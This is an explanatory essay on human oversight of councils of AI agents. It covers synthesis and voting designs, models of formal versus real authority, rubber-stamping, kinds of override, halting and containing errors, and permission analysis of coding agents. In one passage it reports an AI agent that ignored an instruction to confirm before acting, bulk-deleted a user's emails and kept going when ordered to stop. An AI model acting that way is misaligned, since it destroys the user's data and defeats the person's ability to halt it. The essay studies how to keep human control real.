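# Human authority over councils of AI agents: override, attribution and accountability

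## What is a council of AI agents, and where does the human stand in it?

A council of AI agents is a group of AI systems that work on the same question and give a person one combined recommendation, or act once that person approves. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) set to work on a task, often with tools such as web search or the ability to run code. Each agent in the group is a member. The chair is the agent that combines the members' outputs into one text or verdict, and in some designs it is also a member. The principal is the person the council works for and who holds the right to decide.

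In an invented case, the director of a hospital pharmacy must decide by evening whether to recall a batch of an injectable drug, because two wards have reported that patients respond to it less than expected. A needless recall would mean missed doses tonight, but leaving a bad batch on the wards could be worse. Five agents have gone through the supplier's certificates, the storage records and the ward reports. Four advise against a recall, but the fifth advises one because the temperature log has a gap of several hours. A chair then writes the recommendation. How much of the fifth agent's opinion reaches the director depends on the council's design.

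### Karpathy's three stages

The best-known design is llm-council, a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, wrote as a weekend project. He posted it on GitHub in November 2025, as Language Log reported in *LLM Council* (2025). According to VentureBeat, which reviewed the code, the program first sends the user's question to four models in parallel (by default GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4), and each answers alone. Each model then ranks the others' answers, with the names removed, for accuracy and insight. Finally, a chair model, by default Gemini, reads the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes a single reply.

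Karpathy tried the program on book chapters. The models kept ranking GPT-5.1 highest and Claude lowest, but Karpathy found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini's more condensed answers. So the human and the council disagreed about quality even on a task with nothing at stake. The program also has no user roles and keeps no log of who asked what. A hospital would need both, though they hardly matter for a reading companion.

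Companies adopted the pattern quickly. Dataiku's *LLM Council*, a plugin for business software, follows the same sequence of answers, reviews and synthesis, and has roles named Members and Chairman. Perplexity, an AI search company, released a simpler version for consumers, Model Council, in February 2026. Three models answer at once and a separate model reviews and combines the results, as Design Compass reported in *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026).

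In all of these the chair has more influence than any other agent, since a busy principal may read only the chair's text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, measured how much content is lost between the agents' answers and the chair's text. Three models answered 100 research questions without search. A fourth model acted as chair in two separate calls. In the first, it sorted the three answers into notes on claims, agreements, conflicts and sources. In the second, it wrote the final answer from the question and the notes, without seeing the original answers. An AI judge checked every text against a list of points that a good answer should contain.

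The final text kept 51.1% of the points that only one of the three answers had covered, compared with 43.7% when a single call merged the answers directly. About half of these points therefore never reached the reader, even with an intermediate step built to preserve them. The system also saves the notes, so a reviewer can check whether a detail was lost during the sorting or during the writing.

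### Voting, debate and experts who never meet

A council can also do without a chair and simply count. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put voting and debate into one notation, which makes the difference easy to see. Suppose $N$ members answer a question, and write $y_{i,0}$ for the first answer of member $i$. Majority voting applies a counting rule $V$ once and returns the most frequent answer:

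$$y_0 = V(y_{1,0}, \dots, y_{N,0})$$

Debate inserts $T$ rounds of exchange before the count. In round $t$ each member sees the answers that its neighbours gave in round $t-1$ and produces a new answer, $y_{i,t}$. The vote comes only after the last round:

$$y_T = V(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T})$$

Choi and colleagues tested both debate and voting with five copies of a small open model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1% correct, the best variant of debate 73.8%, and a plain vote without debate 76.9%. Voting's lead over debate came almost entirely from a test of simple arithmetic, and the two were about level on most of the other tests. Still, debate improved accuracy little or not at all compared with counting the copies' first answers.

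Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each member has a degree of belief in every possible answer, and adds one count to an answer whenever a neighbour gives it. If every member has a 60% belief in the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers it hears are right, and its expected belief after the round is still 60%. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Individual members' beliefs may still rise or fall. The model leaves out persuasion, because members count their neighbours' answers without weighing the reasons behind them, which is supposed to be the point of a debate. A larger language model, with 32 billion parameters, did better in debate, but voting still accounted for most of the gain.

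Voting also needs answers that can be counted, so it suits "recall or no recall" better than a treatment plan. It also leaves out the reasons, so the pharmacy director would see "no recall, four to one" but nothing about the temperature log. Debate could hide even the disagreement. If the fifth member gives way in the second round and the director sees only the final round, the verdict will appear unanimous.

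*Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes Meta Council, a system whose members cannot give way to each other like this because they never see each other's work. The members can all run on the same underlying model, but their instructions differ, giving each a profession, an analytical method and criteria for deciding. Each member returns a recommendation, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its main considerations, the risks it identifies, and the points on which a reasonable expert might disagree with it. A separate model then writes a document in seven parts: a summary, an analysis by theme, points of consensus, dissenting views, a table of risks, a recommended action and an overall confidence score. The section on dissent gives the name, weight and confidence of each dissenter. In the pharmacy case, the director would find the fifth member's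 dissent there, along with the gap in the log.

Most Meta Council panels also include a "safety officer", a member that looks only for risks, ethical problems and regulatory limits. Its opinion counts double by default, and the document highlights its objections whether or not the majority shares them. Liu calls this a soft veto, which overstates its power. The session stops if the safety officer fails to deliver an opinion, but not if it objects, and Liu states that it cannot override the synthesis on its own. If the fifth member in the pharmacy were the safety officer and the others had ordinary weight, the balance would be four to two instead of four to one. The double weight is only a number in the synthesising model's instructions, so its effect depends on how that model uses it.

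Liu expects that a human reader is unlikely to overlook concerns that the document displays so prominently, but the experiments do not test this. They score free-text answers by how closely their wording matches reference answers, and multiple-choice answers by whether they are right. On one mixed set of multiple-choice questions, the majority vote scored 80%, the synthesis 75%, and the most confident member's answer 50%. On legal questions, the most confident member scored 75% and the synthesis 50%. These results provide no evidence that a written synthesis picks the right option more often than a majority vote does. The better argument for the synthesis is that it preserves the minority's reasons.

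### Three places for the human

A council of any internal design can put the person in one of three positions, which can be compared by what happens when the person does nothing.

When the council only gives advice, nothing happens until the principal acts. The director reads the chair's text, perhaps telephones the wards, and decides. The person can also take a more active part by joining the discussion before there is a verdict. In *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), the user takes turns with two AI participants. A moderator agent makes sure that the user speaks at least once every three turns, and another agent keeps a running list of agreements and open questions beside the conversation. All twelve people who tried the system reported that it helped them consider several perspectives, but this was their own impression and not a measure of whether they decided better.

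When the person approves actions, the council prepares an action, such as an order that clears the batch for use, and software carries it out once the person clicks to approve it. Doing nothing still blocks the order. But the person now decides only whether to accept or reject a finished proposal, and accepting is the quickest way to clear the screen.

When the person watches a running system, doing nothing lets it continue. A council that manages the pharmacy's stock by itself would keep the batch on the wards unless the director noticed something and intervened. This is the position in which a person can most easily have the right to decide (formal authority) without effective control over what happens (real authority).

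The number of agents also changes the human overseer's task. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal OpenAI system solved that problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow, in September 2026 with on the order of 10,000 agents working at once. The agents sent 2.7 million messages in about 88 hours, or more than eight a second, which is far too many for anyone to read. Staff therefore directed the work from outside by choosing the problems, moving agents between them, and using an AI coding tool to condense each group's useful ideas and pass them to the other groups.

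### Why build one?

One reason to use a council is uncertainty about which model to ask. Perplexity presented Model Council as an answer to that problem, since models have different strengths and users cannot easily tell which suits a given task. Another reason is that disagreement can be useful. Thomson Reuters describes a product that treats disagreement between three models as a sign that the user should slow down. A third reason is the hope that members will catch each other's mistakes, which is the hardest of the three to accept without evidence and has the most direct test.

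That test comes from *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Karpathy's code and gave 100 written eye cases to twelve models and three councils. Each council had four members of one class: the flagship models of the large American companies, the faster and cheaper models of the same companies, or open-source models. Every model proposed a diagnosis, four alternatives and five steps for managing the patient. The members then ranked the four anonymous answers, including their own, and the member placed highest on a public leaderboard acted as chair. An AI judge from outside the councils compared each result with an answer written by expert ophthalmologists. The judge marked a result as harmful if it recommended something unsafe or left out something necessary.

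| Class of model | Harmful answers: single models | Harmful answers: council | Correct diagnosis: single models | Correct diagnosis: council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary flagship | 22.5% | 10.0% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Proprietary fast | 31.8% | 16.0% | 86.5% | 96.0% |
| Open-source | 38.5% | 22.0% | 83.2% | 91.0% |

The council roughly halved the rate of harm in the two proprietary classes and cut it by more than 40% in the open-source class. A second AI judge found more harm everywhere and agreed only moderately with the first on which answers were harmful. But it also found that every council produced less harm than its members did on average.

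The single-model averages pool all four members of each council, strong and weak. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers less often than the fast council it belonged to, by seven percentage points, and Misaghi and colleagues suspect that weaker peers diluted its answers. Wu and colleagues tested newer models and found something similar. Their council scored about six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and eight higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on a scale with a maximum of 100, but was level with Claude Opus 5, the best of its three members. So a council seems to do about as well as its best member, sometimes a little worse. That is useful when nobody knows beforehand which member is best, but the case for a council is much weaker for a hospital that does know.

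The councils' remaining harmful answers were also more likely to do harm purely by leaving something out (60.4%, against 44.5% for single models). Misaghi and colleagues suggest this may be because a process that seeks consensus can drop findings that only one member raised, even when they matter to the patient. The gap in the pharmacy's temperature log is such a finding.

No doctor took part in the test. It evaluated the council's written output on cases designed to lead to one diagnosis, not what an ophthalmologist would have decided after reading that output. A better recommendation could still lead to a worse decision if the reader stops checking it, and agreement among advisers itself affects people. Misaghi and colleagues call for trials with physicians in the loop.

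Override is any act by which the pharmacy director rejects, changes, stops or reverses what the council recommends or does, such as ordering the recall against the advice of four of its five members. Attribution means establishing which agent contributed what to the result or caused a failure, such as which agent found the gap in the log and whether the chair left it out. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain the decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences, for example when an inspector asks next month why the batch stayed on the wards.

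## When does the person with the final say really decide?

The pharmacy director can order a recall whatever the council recommends, so she has formal authority, but she may still lack real authority over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how someone can have formal authority without real authority. In one of its examples, a large company, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Each level could overrule the one below, but rarely does when the level below knows much more.

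### What it is worth to look for oneself

In the model, a principal and a subordinate, here the council, face several projects that look identical until someone investigates them. At least one project would be very bad, so neither wants to pick blindly. The best project for the principal is worth $B$ to her. The council's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the council's aims match hers. The council's training and instructions make it favour some options over others, even though it has no career to advance.

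The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$. She can raise $E$ by working harder, at a cost $g(E)$ that climbs more and more steeply. The council learns what they are worth with probability $e$. That leaves three possibilities:

- With probability $E$ the principal knows the payoffs, chooses her own best project and gets $B$.
- With probability $(1-E)e$ only the council knows. She accepts its favourite and gets $\alpha B$.
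- Otherwise nobody knows, nothing happens, and she gets 0.

Her expected payoff, after subtracting the cost of her effort, is therefore

$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\alpha B - g(E)$$

Now suppose she works a little harder and $E$ rises by one percentage point. In that extra one case in a hundred she gets $B$, where she would otherwise have got $e\alpha B$ on average. The gain from looking for herself, per unit of $E$, is the difference:

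$$B - e\alpha B = B(1 - e\alpha)$$

She stops when a little more certainty would cost more than this, which is the point where $g'(E) = B(1-e\alpha)$.

If $B$ is 100, the council understands the case nine times in ten ($e = 0.9$), and its favourite gives the principal 80% of her best payoff ($\alpha = 0.8$), then her gain from informing herself is 100 × (1 − 0.72) = 28. With a stronger council, at $e = 0.98$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the gain is only about 7. If the effort of informing herself lowers her payoff by $g(E) = 50E^2$, a form chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, she does so in 28% of cases with the weaker council and in about 7% with the stronger one.

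The more capable and better aligned the council seems, the less the principal gains from checking it, so real authority moves to the council without anyone changing the rules. Checking less is a reasonable choice rather than laziness, because the principal's expected payoff rises from 76 to 93 with the stronger council, even after subtracting her effort.

In a laboratory experiment, people with the final say usually followed a subordinate's recommendation unless they had the information to choose for themselves. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012) had pairs of volunteers, a principal and a subordinate, choose among 35 face-down cards and one face-up card with a small, safe payoff. One hidden card was best for the principal, another was best for the subordinate, and the rest were worth nothing. Each player could pay for a chance to see all the hidden cards. Principals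 who stayed uninformed followed the subordinate's recommendation 94.1% of the time, and those who were informed always chose the card that was best for them.

Principals also checked less when their interests were closer to the subordinate's. When the subordinate's favourite card gave the principal 20 points out of a possible 40, principals who kept the right to decide put in enough effort for a 66% chance of being informed, on average. When it gave them 35 points, they put in enough for a 48% chance. The model predicted 55% and 45%, so people with the final say worked harder than was worthwhile for them. This is mildly encouraging for human oversight, although the subordinates were people and the principals had no other work to do.

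### How control moves downwards

A principal who oversees many matters has to divide her attention. Under the assumptions above, a director has the same total attention whether she oversees one council like the weaker one or ten, so with ten her chance of being informed about any particular case falls from 28% to 2.8%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem in deployed systems, where human approval of each action "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". People who see many confirmation prompts also get into the habit of approving without reading, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses as approval fatigue.

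Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in overload. Human subordinates put less work into a proposal if they expect the boss to overrule it, so a boss who is too busy to interfere gives them a reason to take the initiative. In the model, the best-run firm always overloads its bosses somewhat. But a council of AI agents doesn't put in less work when a director overrules it. The hospital therefore loses control through overload without gaining this benefit, and the director can check as often as she likes without reducing the council's effort.

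Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal starts to investigate only once the proposal arrives, and every delay costs money. The sooner the decision stops being useful, the sooner she stops investigating and accepts the proposal. If $\alpha$ is high enough, she accepts it without checking. A fast council could help, because five agents that finish by noon leave the director the whole afternoon to check their proposal, but this benefit is lost if the hospital responds to the council's speed by moving the deadline to noon.

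When the principal gets involved also matters. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it. A pharmacy director who first hears about the weak drug when the chair's text arrives is in much the same position.

A second signature may not help either. Suppose two pharmacists share responsibility for the batch, each with half of the stake, and either can act on what they find. Under the same assumptions as before, each now learns the facts in about 12% of cases, because each gains less from looking and may hope the other will do it. The chance that at least one of them knows the facts falls from 28% to 23%. But under a different assumption about effort, where a little checking is easy and a lot is very hard, two checkers do better than one.

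### What happens to human effort beside an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted this model to an organisation that must give the final say to either a human employee or an AI. With a fixed probability $q$, the AI learns what the options are worth, without any effort. When it succeeds, it recommends what is best for the organisation. The employee has to work to find out what the options are worth, and would get a personal payoff $b$ from their own favourite option and $\beta b$ from the AI's.

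If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI has learned nothing, so the gain from working is $(1-q)b$. If the employee has the final say, the gain is $(1-q\beta)b$, which is at least as large. With $b = 100$, $q = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the gain is 10 under AI authority and 28 under human authority. Athey and colleagues describe the lower effort under AI authority as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving the employee the final say reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If $q$ rises to 0.98, the gain under human authority drops from 28 to about 22.

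An organisation can therefore be worse off with an AI than without one. In the simplest version of the model, an employee with no AI always finds the answer, and the employee's favourite option gives the organisation a payoff of 80 out of 100. If an AI has the final say and finds the answer 37.5% of the time, the payoff falls to about 69, because the AI doesn't fully make up for the employee's reduced effort. The AI has to find the answer 75% of the time for the payoff to return to 80. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI, or even one biased against the employee's wishes, because it keeps the employee working.

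The effort in this model is an employee's, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model it was the boss's. The pharmacy director is the council's principal, but she is also an employee of the hospital, which can't see how carefully she read the chair's text.

Experiments support the prediction about effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely undecided. The paper also cites a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review résumés. More precise AI assessments reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%.

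In the fact-checking experiment, however, the drop in effort reduced accuracy only a little. People who were shown the AI's estimate worked less but did better than people who were not. So a drop in effort is not enough to show that the decisions got worse.

### Who chooses the options?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal knows about every project, but a real principal usually considers only the options she is given. Suppose the chair asks the director to choose between "recall" and "no recall", when a third option is to withdraw only the vials that were in the refrigerator during the gap in the temperature log. If no member suggested the third option, or the chair dropped it for brevity, the director may never consider it, however carefully she compares the other two, even though it might be the best one.

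Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives a research team sees can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) extends this point to how trade-offs are framed. "Four of five members see no need for a recall" and "one member found several hours without temperature data" are both true of the same case, but they encourage different decisions.

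Some of this control lies outside the organisation, with the developers who train the models. Park gave four language models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and one that served the company's commercial interests. In one dilemma, contamination in a food plant was below the legal limit but rising, and the company could halt production or keep producing and monitor the contamination. Park then added pressure towards the commercial option, such as a looming bankruptcy, and counted how often a model that had favoured caution changed its majority answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched in 1 of 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, and GPT-5 mini in 15 of 60. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, switched in 20 of 30 before its developer trained it to follow instructions and values, and in 5 of 57 afterwards.

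Many people would be glad that a model still prioritises food safety when someone mentions bankruptcy. The models were also small and the prompts short, and newer models may respond differently to a detailed account of an organisation's policy. But the tests show that a vendor's training can determine in advance which recommendations a customer is likely to get. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that AI agents have no interest of their own in gathering power, so the people who design and configure them hold the actual control when it differs from formal authority. In the hospital, whoever wrote the chair's instructions may have more influence over recalls than the director does.

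### A test for ratification

Ratification means approving a recommendation without a judgement of one's own that could have changed the outcome. The test is whether the outcome would have been different if the director had come to the opposite view. That alone is too easy to pass, since almost anyone with a "reject" button can say they could have pressed it. Besides the power to refuse, the director must have been able to reach the opposite view, which requires the evidence, the objections to the recommendation, and enough time to consider them. Zheng and colleagues similarly hold that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else.

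Imagine that the director gets the chair's text with the fifth member's dissent and the temperature log attached. She calls the storeroom. A technician explains that the sensor was out for replacement during the gap in the log, and sends readings from a backup thermometer, which stayed between 3 and 6 degrees. The director approves the recommendation and the batch stays on the wards. Although she agreed with the council, she made the decision, because if the backup had shown 15 degrees she would have ordered a recall, and the recall would have gone ahead.

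In the other version, she opens a list of fourteen approvals at ten to six. One of them reads "No recall. Confidence: high." The dissent is in an attachment that the list doesn't mention, and the evening medication round starts at six. She clicks "approve". As in the first version, the batch stays on the wards and her name appears in the record. She had the power to refuse, but she didn't have the evidence, the objection or enough time, so she only ratified the decision.

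These two afternoons would look the same in a log of approvals. The number of overrides isn't a reliable guide either. As Aghion and Tirole point out, subordinates may hold back a proposal they expect the boss to reject, so a boss with a lot of control may rarely have to overrule anyone. The same could happen with a council if someone tunes it on the director's past decisions until it recommends only what she tends to approve.

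Approving recommendations unread can be a deliberate choice rather than a loss of control. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from a deliberate policy of leaving minor matters to subordinates. If the director rules that unanimous recommendations about low-risk stock can go through unread, she has made a decision about a class of cases. It then makes sense to apply the test to that rule, by asking whether she had evidence of how the council performs on such cases, whether she heard the objections, and whether she can withdraw the rule. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) uses the term "informal delegation" for cases where a boss keeps the right to decide but often rubber-stamps. This kind of delegation becomes a problem when the principal has not chosen it.

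### Isn't it efficient to approve a good council?

Even so, ratification may be reasonable when the council knows more than the director and wants nearly the same things, because her time is better spent elsewhere. The model supports this, since the principal's payoff was 93 with the council she hardly checked and 76 with the one she checked more often.

The fact-checking experiment supports it too. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, people would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimate. In a later round, Agarwal and colleagues compared several arrangements. People who judged every statement with the AI's estimate in front of them were right 72.3% of the time. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, accuracy was 74.9%. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol,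 the best mix of human and AI decisions would be barely better than leaving everything to the AI. If accuracy were all that mattered, a human check on that task would be hard to justify.

But those estimates deserved trust because Agarwal and colleagues had adjusted them using a database of about 42,000 statements with known answers, until statements the AI rated 80% likely to be true were true 80% of the time. The hospital has no comparable database of drug recalls with known correct decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's model the principal knows $\alpha$, but the director sees only a recommendation and doesn't know how well the council's aims match hers.

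A mistake about $\alpha$ can substantially lower the director's payoff. Suppose she believes she has the stronger council, with $e = 0.98$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, but $\alpha$ is actually 0.5 because someone wrote instructions that give far too much weight to avoiding shortages. The gain from looking is then 51, but she acts as if it were 7. She informs herself in 7% of cases and expects a payoff of 93, but gets about 52. If she had known the true $\alpha$, she would have informed herself in 51% of cases and got 62. She is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because she would have to check the council's work to find it, and she rarely checks because she trusts the council.

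The formula may undervalue checking for another reason. Aghion and Tirole treat the principal's knowledge as a substitute for the subordinate's, so once she is informed, she doesn't need the subordinate's proposal. Orzach and Quist model a boss whose effort can instead complement the employee's, for instance by finding a flaw in an idea that neither of them would want to pursue. The director's call to the storeroom similarly built on the council's work, using its finding about the log to ask a question that the council had not answered.

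The reply about $\alpha$ is weakest where decisions are frequent and their results soon become known. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a system that continually adjusts an AI's authority by updating an estimate of its performance. With this approach, a hospital could have enough evidence within weeks to let a council reorder bandages independently, but gathering enough evidence for recalls would take far longer. Even if the hospital checked 100 recommendations and found no serious error, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 checks without a serious error, and a vendor might replace the underlying model long before then. Some errors may also never be discovered, such as a recommendation that leaves a slightly weak drug on the wards.

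The efficiency argument is right for many routine decisions, and a hospital that required careful human review of all of them would waste its pharmacists' time. The argument is much less convincing for rare decisions whose results are hidden.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Even if the council were always right about the facts, one reason to leave the decision with a person is that some decisions depend on values. The council can estimate how many patients would miss a dose tonight and how likely the drug is to be too weak, but no measurement can settle how much of one risk is worth accepting to avoid the other. A model's training supplies an answer anyway. Park also asked the Llama model to rank the competing claims of five groups in business decisions. Before the training in instructions and values, it put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards,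 it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Many people would prefer the later ranking, but a company that adopts the model gets it without having chosen it.

However, a person's values enter the decision only if she thinks about it, so a director who clicks "approve" at the end of the day without thinking adds none of hers. The hospital could also write its priorities into the council's instructions and have the council apply them consistently, which might reflect the hospital's values better than a tired director would. Whether that works depends on how far the instructions can shift the model, and in Park's tests they often did not shift it very far.

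Another reason to give a person the final say is legitimacy. Patients may accept a mistake from a pharmacist who is appointed by the hospital, bound by professional rules and able to explain herself, but refuse to accept the same mistake from software. Agarwal and colleagues mention a possible "societal preference" for human final decisions as a reason to study arrangements without automation. That preference could fade as people get used to AI decisions. And if the pharmacist only ratifies the software's decision, patients are trusting a human judgement that no person made. Zheng and colleagues warn that the person may then take the blame for outcomes she had no meaningful way to control.

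Aghion and Tirole themselves give a third reason, which is rare disasters. A principal may want to keep the right to decide because the subordinate's choice could sometimes be terrible for her, with a strongly negative $\alpha$. Suppose a council does excellent work in 199 cases out of 200 and causes a loss of 10,000 in the other one. That loss averages 50 per decision, on a scale where the best ordinary result is worth 100. This is still an argument about outcomes, but the human only needs to notice the terrible case, not to be more accurate in general.

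Unfortunately, human overseers may be worst at that. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and for situations that need deep familiarity and skill, which are the cases where oversight matters most. A director who has approved 199 sound recommendations has had little practice at spotting the unsound one. A whole profession could get out of practice in the same way. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people whose efforts to learn also add to a shared stock of knowledge. If AI advice becomes accurate enough and people respond by learning much less, that stock can eventually vanish, although each person still gets good advice. This is a theoretical possibility, not something they observed, but the harm from ratifying AI advice in this way wouldn't show up in any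 single decision.

A principal who knows less than the council can still withhold approval. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe an uninformed principal who refuses to approve anything until the subordinate proves that the proposal isn't the harmful one. The director could likewise refuse to leave the batch on the wards until someone shows her that the drug stayed cold during the gap. She wouldn't have to redo the work of five agents, but she would have to know which disaster to ask about. She would also need proof she can verify, such as a reading from the backup thermometer, rather than a fifth agent's assurance that the gap is harmless.

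## What does it take for a human to be able to overrule or stop a council?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried out an AI agent called OpenClaw on her email inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she sent it instant messages ordering it to stop. They didn't work, and Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying she "had to run to my Mac mini" to stop it.

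Yue had the right to stop the agent and could see what it was doing wrong, but she couldn't stop it from her phone. To overrule a council, a person needs the technical power to make a decision take effect, knowledge that something is wrong, and enough time to act. It must also still be possible to stop or reverse the council's action. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a physician who disputes an AI's diagnosis. The physician must be able to correct the diagnosis, and the system must then use the corrected version.

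### Seven kinds of override

The conditions differ with what the override is meant to do.

| Override | Example in the pharmacy | What the director needs | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a recommendation | She refuses to accept "no recall" | A reason to doubt it, and the power to order a recall herself | After patients have received the drug |
| Change it | She recalls only the vials from one refrigerator | Knowledge of the third option, and a way to edit the order | After the original order has gone out |
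| Reassign a task | She has a different agent read the temperature log again | Knowledge of which task went wrong, and control over who does it | After the chair's text has gone out with the faulty result |
| Take a task over | She questions the supplier herself | Her own access to the records, and the skill to use them | When too little time remains to do the work by hand |
| Remove a member | She drops an agent that misread a certificate | Knowledge of which member was wrong, and the power to withdraw its permissions | After other members have used its output |
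| Halt the run | She stops all the agents | A stop command that reaches every agent and outside system involved | After an outside system has carried out an order |
| Undo an effect | She cancels an order for replacement vials | A record of what the council did, and a supplier who accepts cancellations | After the supplier's deadline for cancelling |

Changing a task mid-run is hard because a new instruction doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the director narrows the recall after an agent has told three wards to return every vial, the agent has to contact those wards again. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this situation. It tests agents on long website tasks while the user adds to the task, revises it or withdraws part of it, and the websites keep the changes the agent has already made.

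Removing an agent from the council can also leave it running elsewhere in the hospital, which the director may not expect. If the agent works for the purchasing department too, it keeps running on that department's permission after the pharmacy withdraws its own. *VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing permissions from AI agents, requires this so that one department can't shut down another's work by accident.

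The removed member's mistakes may also remain in the other members' work. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small smart-home system. A planning agent wrote a schedule with one wrong entry, and an assistant that answered users' requests read it and began switching a desk lamp wrongly. A separate agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule. An alarm identified the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started work, by which time seven wrong lamp commands had gone through. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13 wrong commands still to come, because the assistant already had the entry in its memory. Stopping the whole team that shared the schedule prevented all 13, but it also shut down the assistant.

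Zhan and colleagues' own system keeps a log of which agent has read which output. When an alarm goes off, it follows the log forward from the faulty output and pauses only the agents that the error has reached, or only their access to the devices. This stopped all 13 lamp commands and left the separate agent's work untouched. However, in a test with 63 agents, the log fell tens of seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs stayed free of faulty actions after the alarm. The log also overstates how far an error has spread, since an agent may read a wrong figure without using it. In a trial with three coding agents that revised a document together, the system marked 11 of 22 messages as contaminated because of three outdated texts.

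A pharmacy director who drops the agent that misread a certificate should also discard the chair's text and have the other members redo whatever they wrote after reading that agent's report. In a council whose members never see each other's answers, only the chair's text needs replacing.

A person can't undo everything a council does, even when the software appears to allow it. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agent systems, can return a workflow to an earlier state and run the later steps again. This restores the program's own records, but it doesn't unsend an email or reverse a dose of medicine already given.

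### Whose consent is necessary?

A director may believe that nothing happens without her approval, while the software allows an agent to act alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check which groups of participants, whether people or AI agents, could bring about a given outcome, such as deleting a file or granting someone access.

A group is a *minimal sufficient coalition* if its members can bring about the outcome together but could not if any one of them dropped out. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that wants to compensate a client. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition exists and the client gets nothing. If the case handler can pay directly, the case handler alone is a coalition. If the case handler can only request a payment and a reviewer must approve it, the two of them form the only coalition.

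Two measures summarise a whole system. Let $X$ be the list of outcomes under test, $X_C$ the outcomes that at least one coalition can bring about under setting $C$, and $m(x)$ the size of the smallest coalition for outcome $x$. Then

$$v = \frac{|X_C|}{|X|}, \qquad \bar{m} = \frac{1}{|X_C|}\sum_{x \in X_C} m(x)$$

System authority, $v$, is the share of outcomes that the system can bring about. Authority separation, $\bar{m}$, is the average number of participants who must act together to bring one about. In the bank, giving the case handler direct access to payments raises system authority, and adding the reviewer raises authority separation.

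Chen and colleagues applied this to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They tested 13 settings on 599 outcomes, which ranged from editing files to deploying software and changing business records. These are the results for nine of the settings:

| Setting | Possible outcomes (of 599) | One participant is enough | Two must act | Three must act | Authority separation |
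|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with AI review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
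| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 |

A user who switches Codex to Full Access is mostly giving up a veto. Despite its name, the mode adds only two outcomes to those the agent can reach, but it lets the agent reach alone the 279 outcomes that require a second participant in the other two modes.

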